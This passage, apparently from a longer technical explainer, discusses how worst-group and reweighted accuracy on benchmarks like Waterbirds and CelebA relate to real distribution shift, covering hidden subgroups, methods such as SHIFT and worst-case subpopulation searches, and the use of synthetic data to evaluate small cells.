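Benchmark papers usually print an average accuracy next to the worst-group accuracy. For Waterbirds, this is often the average reweighted to the training proportions, as in the 2019 figures of Sagawa and colleagues. It estimates how the classifier would score on new images with the same mixture as the training data, which they call in-distribution accuracy. Other papers use different weights. For the example classifier, the averages are:

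| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training proportions | 96.8% |
| Released test set | 85.4% |
| Equal weight for each cell | 83.5% |

Yang and colleagues call the equally weighted average of group accuracies "adjusted accuracy", and Kim and colleagues report a mean group accuracy. Averages from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same weights.

Accuracy on the rare cells barely affects the reweighted average. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a classifier that got all such images wrong could still average 98.8%. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues reported that, after a short training run, a standard network averaged 93.8% on Waterbirds and a network trained for the worst cell averaged 93.2%. Accuracy on the worst cell was 6.7% for the standard network and 86.0% for the other.

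Reweighting may change little for CelebA, but sources disagree about whether its proportions shift between the training and test sets. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states that blond people make up 15% of the training images and a larger share of the test set, whereas Sun and colleagues found no significant shift in the cell proportions. The counts for blond men support Sun and colleagues, at least for that cell. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images and 0.90% of the test images (180 of 19,962, according to *ODP-Bench* by Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025). If the other cells are equally stable, the ordinary test average already measures performance on the training mixture, and only the worst-group score involves a shift.

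### How researchers use the benchmarks now

Worst-group accuracy was still the main score for new training methods in 2025 and 2026. Qiao and colleagues reported 92.9% on Waterbirds for a method that learns how much weight to give each training example, compared with 74.9% for standard training. They acknowledge that their method lowers average accuracy. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported 93.1% for a method that splits the training data by how strongly the network's features support each label.

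If the worst cell has 642 images, the lead of 0.2 points is about one image, and the standard error from sampling the cell is about one point. Wang and colleagues also caution that their main table compares published results obtained under different protocols.

Those differences can be large. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 60.0% in the 2019 results of Sagawa and colleagues, 69.1% in those of Yang and colleagues and 74.9% in those of Qiao and colleagues. Group DRO scored 73.1% without recorded groups in the main results of Yang and colleagues, but 91.4% with them in the table of Qiao and colleagues.

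Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of their network under matched conditions. Before refitting the final layers, they measured worst-group accuracies of 78.9% and 69.0%. After refitting both layers on data that gave each cell equal weight, they measured 90.3% and 90.6%. The ten-point gap therefore came from the final layers rather than from what the networks had learned to recognise.

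Yu and colleagues used the benchmarks to compare ten algorithms that predict a classifier's performance on new, unlabeled data, instead of comparing training methods. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, the new data consisted only of the cell on which earlier studies had found the worst results. On each dataset, they compared each algorithm's predicted ranking of 30 trained models with the true ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rankings agree, and −1 means that they are reversed. They counted an algorithm as effective if its correlation exceeded 0.7.

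| Dataset | Effective algorithms, out of ten | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificially corrupted photographs) | 9 | 0.746 |
| Waterbirds | 1 | 0.059 |
| CelebA | 0 | 0.042 |
| CheXpert | 1 | −0.248 |

The three subpopulation datasets had the lowest averages of all 29 in the benchmark. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models are overconfident in these cells. A network that associates blond hair with women may classify a blond man as not blond with high confidence, and an algorithm that relies on confidence would then predict high accuracy.

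To check whether small subpopulations were the problem, they also tested five of the algorithms on one category at a time in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, so they concluded that the spurious correlation is a key factor.

This explanation may not cover every algorithm. COT, for example, compares the labels a model predicts on the new data with the true labels in the validation data, and gives a lower performance estimate the more they differ. Every image in the Waterbirds test cell shows a waterbird. If about 23% of the validation images are waterbirds, as in training, COT would rate a model that labels 23% of the cell "waterbird" above one that labels all of it correctly. Its correlation on Waterbirds was −0.96, nearly a complete reversal. The PACS check left out COT because it used only algorithms that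 don't need a variety of labels. The change to a single label could therefore explain COT's failure without any spurious correlation.

A series of mixtures would separate these explanations better than a single cell. The evaluator could first change the dependence between label and group while keeping both marginals fixed, then change the label marginal while keeping label and group independent. Yu and colleagues did something similar with corrupted photographs. They varied the severity of the corruption over five levels and found that one algorithm became less reliable as severity increased.

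### What a curve adds to the score

Two classifiers with the same worst-group accuracy can have different weaknesses. Suppose a second classifier correctly classifies 99% of landbirds and 65% of waterbirds, whatever the background.

| | Example classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Interaction contrast I | 0.54 | 0 |
| Accuracy at the training proportions | 96.8% | 91.1% |
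| Accuracy at the test proportions | 85.4% | 91.5% |

The second classifier is poor at waterbirds. A lower threshold or more pictures of waterbirds might help it, but the example classifier also needs to depend less on the background. The dependence curve distinguishes the two because it is steep for the example classifier and flat for the second.

A curve can also show that the classifier with the better worst-group score is less accurate for a particular use. In the previous section's comparison of two networks from Sun and colleagues, the ordinary network has the lower worst-group accuracy, 86.0% against 88.4%. But with the marginals of the released test set, it is more accurate overall whenever more than about 39% of birds are on their matching background. In a nature reserve's photographs, the share would usually be higher than that.

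A classifier may need to be accurate in every cell, not just overall. For example, if the cells are groups of patients, a hospital may require a minimum accuracy in each group, however rare. Worst-group accuracy shows directly whether the classifier meets this requirement, whereas a curve of overall accuracy can stay high even if the classifier misclassifies nearly everyone in a small cell.

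## When the curve does not predict performance after a real shift

A forecast from an accuracy curve depends on the fixed-cell assumption. If the cell accuracies at a new site differ from those in the test set, the forecast is wrong by

actual accuracy − forecast = Σ q(y,g) × [a_new(y,g) − a_test(y,g)]

where q is the table of cell proportions at the new site. Knowing q perfectly doesn't reduce this error.

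### How the cells change

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) distinguishes changes in how common a disease is (prevalence shift), who the patients are (population shift), how the disease appears in the body (manifestation shift), how scanners produce the images (acquisition shift) and how people label them (annotation shift). The fixed-cell assumption allows for prevalence shift, but it allows for population shift only if the recorded group captures every difference between the populations that affects the images. Manifestation, acquisition and annotation shift usually violate the assumption because they change what is inside the cells.

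**A hidden subgroup.** Suppose most of the waterbirds on land in a test set stand on grass and a few stand in car parks, but nobody recorded which. The example classifier gets 65% of the whole cell right but does much worse on the birds in car parks. At a new site, a harbour town, car parks are more common.

| Waterbirds on land | Accuracy | Share of cell, test set | Share of cell, new site |
|---|---|---|---|
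| On grass | 75% | 80% | 40% |
| In car parks | 25% | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy in the whole cell | | 65% | 45% |

Each of the four cells makes up 25% of the photographs at the new site. The evaluator knows this, reweights the test set to match, and forecasts an accuracy of 83.5%. The true accuracy is 78.5%, even though every proportion in the evaluator's table is correct. The forecast is too high because the subgroup's share of its cell rose by 40 percentage points, and the classifier is 50 points less accurate on the subgroup than on the rest of the cell. The cell makes up a quarter of the data, so the error is 0.25 × 0.40 × 50 = 5 points.

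The error bars don't account for this. On the released Waterbirds test set, the forecast has a 95% interval from 82.4% to 84.6%, which excludes the true value. More photographs from the same source would narrow the interval without correcting the forecast.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). For example, the label "lung cancer" covers both solid and subsolid tumours, which look different. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) gives two reasons a classifier may do poorly on a subclass. Some subclasses resemble the opposite label and are hard for any classifier. Others are rare in the training data, so the classifier learns them poorly. Rebalancing the training data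 can help only with the rare ones. In either case, the forecast will be wrong if the subclass becomes more common.

A new camera or scanner can make inputs look different, which can change a classifier's answers for every combination of label and group. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that such a change in inputs can affect a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is.

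The example classifier predicts "waterbird" for 28% of the released test set. Suppose this rises to 35% at a new site, where half of each kind of bird is still on water. Waterbirds may have risen from 22% to 33% of the photographs, in which case accuracy is 84.7%. Or the share of waterbirds could be unchanged, but a hazy lens makes the classifier mistake 22% of landbirds for waterbirds instead of 13%, in which case accuracy is 78.3%. An evaluator who estimated the label proportions from the classifier's predictions would assume the first explanation and, if the lens were the real cause, miss most of the drop in accuracy.

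The curve can fail to predict performance when the new site's annotators define the labels differently. Suppose the test set's annotators counted kingfishers as landbirds, but the new site's annotators count them as waterbirds. Kingfishers make up 5% of the photographs, and the classifier calls 90% of them landbirds. Its accuracy on kingfishers falls from 90% to 10%, which lowers overall accuracy by 4 points, although the birds and the classifier have not changed. The recorded share of waterbirds also rises by 5 points, so the change looks like ordinary label shift.

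**Missing labels.** A hospital knows the result of a blood test only for patients whose doctor ordered it. If the decision to test depended only on the label and the recorded group, it would change only the cell proportions, and reweighting could correct for it. If doctors also consider symptoms, the labelled patients in a cell differ from the unlabelled ones. Pfohl and colleagues warn that comparisons between subgroups may be invalid under this kind of selection unless the evaluator states how the selection works.

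Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for selective labels and a change of hospital together. The simplest version of their method gives a labelled patient more weight if similar patients rarely get a label or are more common at the target hospital. The full version also models the expected loss, to reduce the effect of errors in these weights. They tested it on American intensive care records, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. At three hospitals with different patients, correcting for only one of the two problems could give a misleading estimate, and the joint method had the least bias.

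With real laboratory results, the joint method's error estimate for one heart marker was significantly higher than the uncorrected one at two of the three hospitals. Neither estimate could be checked against the true error, because the untested patients have no results. In simulations, all the methods became more biased when selection depended on something unrecorded or when the probability of the outcome given the inputs changed. That probability usually changes when the label proportions or the dependence change, so the joint method doesn't replace the cell weights used here.

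### Checking the forecast

An evaluator can begin by splitting the cells by any other recorded attribute, such as the camera, the season or the patient's age. An attribute matters only if accuracy varies with it inside a cell and its share of the cell is likely to change. The product used for the car parks gives the size of the effect. For example, if a cell makes up 5% of the data and the accuracy gap is 20 points, a 10-point change in the attribute's share moves the forecast by only 0.1 points. If the effect is large, the evaluator should calculate the weights from the finer cells, although each will contain fewer examples.

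The recorded attributes may not identify the groups on which the classifier fails. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically relevant failures in medical imaging don't always match developers' metadata. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest labelling suspected subsets by hand, looking for patterns in the errors, or using a clustering algorithm. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) compares the subgroups found by such an algorithm with splits by age and sex, and averages over random seeds because the algorithm finds different subgroups on different runs.

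Clustering may work when the classifier is much less accurate on one subclass than on another. *No Subclass Left Behind* argues that such a large gap means that the classifier's own features partly separate the two. Even if clustering finds a car-park subgroup, the evaluator still has to estimate how common car parks will be.

**Labelled data from a second site.** A stronger check is to label some examples from the new site, reweight the old test set to the new site's cell proportions, and compare the two accuracies. In the harbour town, this splits the fall in accuracy as follows:

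| | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Old test set as released | 85.4% | |
| Old test set, reweighted to the new proportions | 83.5% | −1.9 points |
| Labelled data from the new site | 78.5% | −5.0 points |

The first change comes from the proportions, and the second from changes in accuracy within the cells. With 100 labelled photographs in each cell at the new site, the gap of 5.0 points has a standard error of about 1.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator should then compare the accuracies cell by cell. Here the whole gap comes from waterbirds on land, where accuracy is 20 points lower, with a standard error of about 5. This comparison is worthwhile even when the overall accuracies agree, because a gain in one cell can offset a loss in another.

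**Finding the cause.** Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, describe a procedure called SHIFT for finding out where and why a model got worse. It needs labelled data from both sites, and the user sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest fall in performance worth investigating. It then runs two stages of tests:

1. It tests whether any large enough subgroup lost too much performance, either because the inputs changed or because the outcome became more or less likely for the same inputs.
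2. If so, it tests whether a change in one variable, or a few, is enough to explain the loss.

To avoid selection bias, it uses part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test it.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When they moved the model from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the new hospital's patients. The tests pointed to the number of emergency visits. Singh and colleagues then found that the two hospitals' data extraction procedures counted these visits differently. After they corrected the count, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy in any subgroup. Reweighting the test set by diagnosis and patient group could not have revealed this fault.

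The performance of a second model, which predicts public health insurance coverage, fell by 13.7% when it was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup and the demographic variables that SHIFT had flagged raised its AUC from 69.2% to 74.8%, compared with 73.0% for retraining on everyone. The intervals for the two updates overlap, so it is uncertain whether the targeted one is better.

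SHIFT can also miss real changes. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each site, it detected a change in outcomes within a subgroup only 56% of the time. An alarm about outcomes also doesn't prove that the fixed-cell assumption has failed, because a change in the cell proportions alone can cause one. The statistic in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) separates changes in the inputs from changes in how labels depend on them. It could help detect a change in annotation guidelines, but the same caution applies. An evaluator should match the cell proportions first and then look for remaining differences.

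Faults in data processing are worth checking for separately. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most methods for explaining a change in performance don't distinguish a new population from a fault in how the features were produced, although both can alter the same features. The paper tests the two together to measure how much a data fault affects performance while the population is also changing.

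### Searching for the worst subpopulation

An evaluator who doesn't know which proportions will change can search for the most damaging change. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, ask the user to name fixed variables, whose distribution must stay the same, and changeable variables, whose distribution may shift for any given values of the fixed ones. The user also chooses what share k of the data to keep. The method works as follows:

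1. Model the expected loss for each combination of fixed and changeable values, using part of the data.
2. For each combination of fixed values, keep the share k of cases with the highest expected loss.
3. Estimate the average loss of those cases on the rest of the data, with a correction for errors in the model.
4. Repeat with other values of k and plot the result.

Suppose the mix of bird types is fixed and the backgrounds can change. On the released Waterbirds test set, the example classifier scores 85.4% when k is 100%. At 80%, the method keeps every bird on the wrong background but drops some of the others, and accuracy falls to 82.3%. At 50%, only birds on the wrong background remain, and accuracy is 72.8%, the worst case given earlier for a fixed share of waterbirds.

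With two labels and two groups, the cell accuracies already provide these figures. The method is more useful with many variables, or with continuous ones such as age, because a table of cells would be too large or have too few examples in each cell. It also finds the harmful direction of shift without testing a grid of proportions. But the user has to sort the variables correctly into fixed and changeable ones, and have enough data to model the loss. The method still assumes that everything else stays the same given those variables, which is the fixed-cell assumption with finer cells. It also can't assess events that never occur in the data, so it can't use emergency department records to estimate how a model would perform in intensive care.

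Subbaswamy and colleagues compared one estimate with a real shift. Their model diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from emergency department records. They held the patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let how often doctors ordered a laboratory test change. The rate was 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at a second. The worst subpopulation with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the first hospital's patients. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

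This is encouraging, but it is one comparison between two hospitals in the same network with similar patients. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because only 2.1% of patients at the first hospital had sepsis, so a program that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% accurate. A worst-case estimate should usually be too pessimistic, so the close match could mean that the real shift happened to be nearly the worst possible, or that some other difference between the hospitals also lowered accuracy.

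In the subpopulations where the search found the model did worst, test orders were less correlated with sepsis, so the model should do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. But doubling the ordering rate lowered accuracy only slightly.

### Limiting the search to small shifts

Thams and colleagues object that the worst subpopulation can be implausible. In their simulated hospital, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If k is below 27%, the worst subpopulation contains only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who weren't. No sensible testing policy would produce such a group. It is also hard to know in advance which values of k are realistic.

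Another approach is to add a number δ to the log-odds of an attribute, as described earlier, and search for the worst shift. In Waterbirds, δ₀ could change the log-odds that a landbird is on water, and δ₁ could change the log-odds that a waterbird is on water. The search covers only shifts whose overall size, √(δ₀² + δ₁²), is within a limit λ that the user sets.

Searching directly, by reweighting the data for each candidate shift, is slow and tends to favour shifts whose large weights make the estimate noisy. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a Taylor expansion, a curve that matches its value, slope and curvature at the original mixture:

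loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

With several δs, the slope is a list of numbers and the curvature is a table of numbers. The slope is computed from the covariance between the loss and the attribute, so the evaluator can estimate it from the original data without any weights.

For the example classifier on the released test set, accuracy falls by about 4.7 points when δ₀ rises by one unit, and by about 1.7 points when δ₁ falls by one unit. The curvature is zero because each kind of bird is split evenly between the backgrounds. With λ set to 1, the worst shift under this approximation puts 72% of landbirds and 42% of waterbirds on water. The approximation predicts a loss of 5.0 points, and the exact loss is 4.7. Most of the shift affects landbirds because there are more of them.

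Thams and colleagues tested the search on a gender classifier, using artificial faces from a generator trained on CelebA. The shift had 31 parameters, covering attributes such as baldness and lipstick. Because they could generate new faces for any mixture, they could measure the true accuracy after each shift. They repeated the test with 100 validation sets and a λ of 2.

| | Taylor search | Direct search by reweighting |
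|---|---|---|
| Average fall in accuracy | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Average true accuracy after the shift | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Average accuracy each search predicted | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| Average running time | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The Taylor search found the more damaging shift in 96% of cases. The direct search predicted a much larger fall than occurred, probably because it selected shifts that looked damaging by chance. When Thams and colleagues used the Taylor search to choose the shift and reweighting only to estimate its effect, reweighting was about as accurate as the Taylor estimate. Reweighting therefore seems adequate for evaluating a given small shift but poor for choosing one.

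Unlike a hand-drawn curve, a single search can cover many attributes at once while keeping the shift small. The method needs a sensible λ, a suitable formula for the shift and a record of every attribute that changes. The choice of λ strongly affects the result: raising it from 2 to 8 increased the average fall to 23%. Translating the worst shift back into ordinary percentages helps in judging whether anyone would expect it. The approximation is less reliable for larger shifts.

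The experiment doesn't test the fixed-cell assumption, because the same generator produced the faces before and after each shift. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers changes in the relationships between attributes but doesn't directly extend to changes in the images that go with a given set of attributes.

### Generating examples for thin cells

Reweighted estimates are noisy when a cell has only a few examples. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, generate more examples instead. Their method, 3S Testing, is mainly for data in tables:

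1. Train a generator on the real test set so that it can produce complete records from a few chosen values, such as age and sex.
2. Draw those values from the distribution expected at the new site.
3. Have the generator fill in the remaining values, including the label if it is not one of the chosen values.
4. Run the classifier on the generated records and measure its accuracy.

The generator adds no new observations, but it can reduce noise by applying patterns from well-represented groups to small ones. Van Breugel and colleagues checked estimates for subgroups defined by two attributes against a much larger set of real data. The mean absolute error was 11.9 with the generator, compared with 20.3 for the real test set alone.

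They also estimated how accurate models built on American cancer records would be on British ones. The only British information they used was the distributions of some features. The average error in estimated accuracy across seven kinds of classifier was 0.023, compared with 0.258 for the unadjusted American test set and 0.180 when they resampled real American records to match the British features. Resampling had a smaller error than their method for one of the seven classifiers.

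The method adds the assumption that the generator has learned what examples in a thin cell really look like. It also still assumes that the other features keep the same distribution for given values of the chosen ones. If the few waterbirds on land in a test set all stand on grass, a generator trained on them is unlikely to produce gulls in car parks. Van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and use the spread of the results as an error bar, but this can't reveal a mistake that all the generators share. They also warn that the method may fail for groups with only a handful of examples, where an evaluator would most like to use it.

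Later work suggests checking which metrics the synthetic data can reliably estimate. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) ran the same disease classifier on 16,761 real image slices and an equal number of synthetic ones. AUC differed by only about 0.001, but accuracy differed by 0.9 points, and precision and F1 were among the metrics that differed by 1.8 to 3.5 points. Synthetic images may therefore preserve the ranking of cases but shift the classifier's scores relative to the decision threshold, which can change the accuracy curve.

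Matching each column of the real data separately isn't enough to validate a generator. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* gives the example of a generator that takes each record's label from another record chosen at random. The inputs and labels each have the right distribution, but the labels no longer depend on the inputs. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) adds that a faithful generator also reproduces any bias in its training data, and that confidence intervals are badly wrong if an analyst treats its output as real observations.

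Checking synthetic data properly requires real data that was withheld from the generator. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) reports that on some clinical data, a naive check put the rate of invalid synthetic examples near zero, while a check against withheld data put it near 0.8. Small cells have little data to withhold, but an evaluator can test the generator on a large cell by treating part of its data as a small sample. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) describes a test that uses 20% of a group's test data as the small sample and the rest as the truth. If the synthetic estimate is no closer to the truth than the estimate from the small real sample, there is little reason to trust the generator on cells too small to check.
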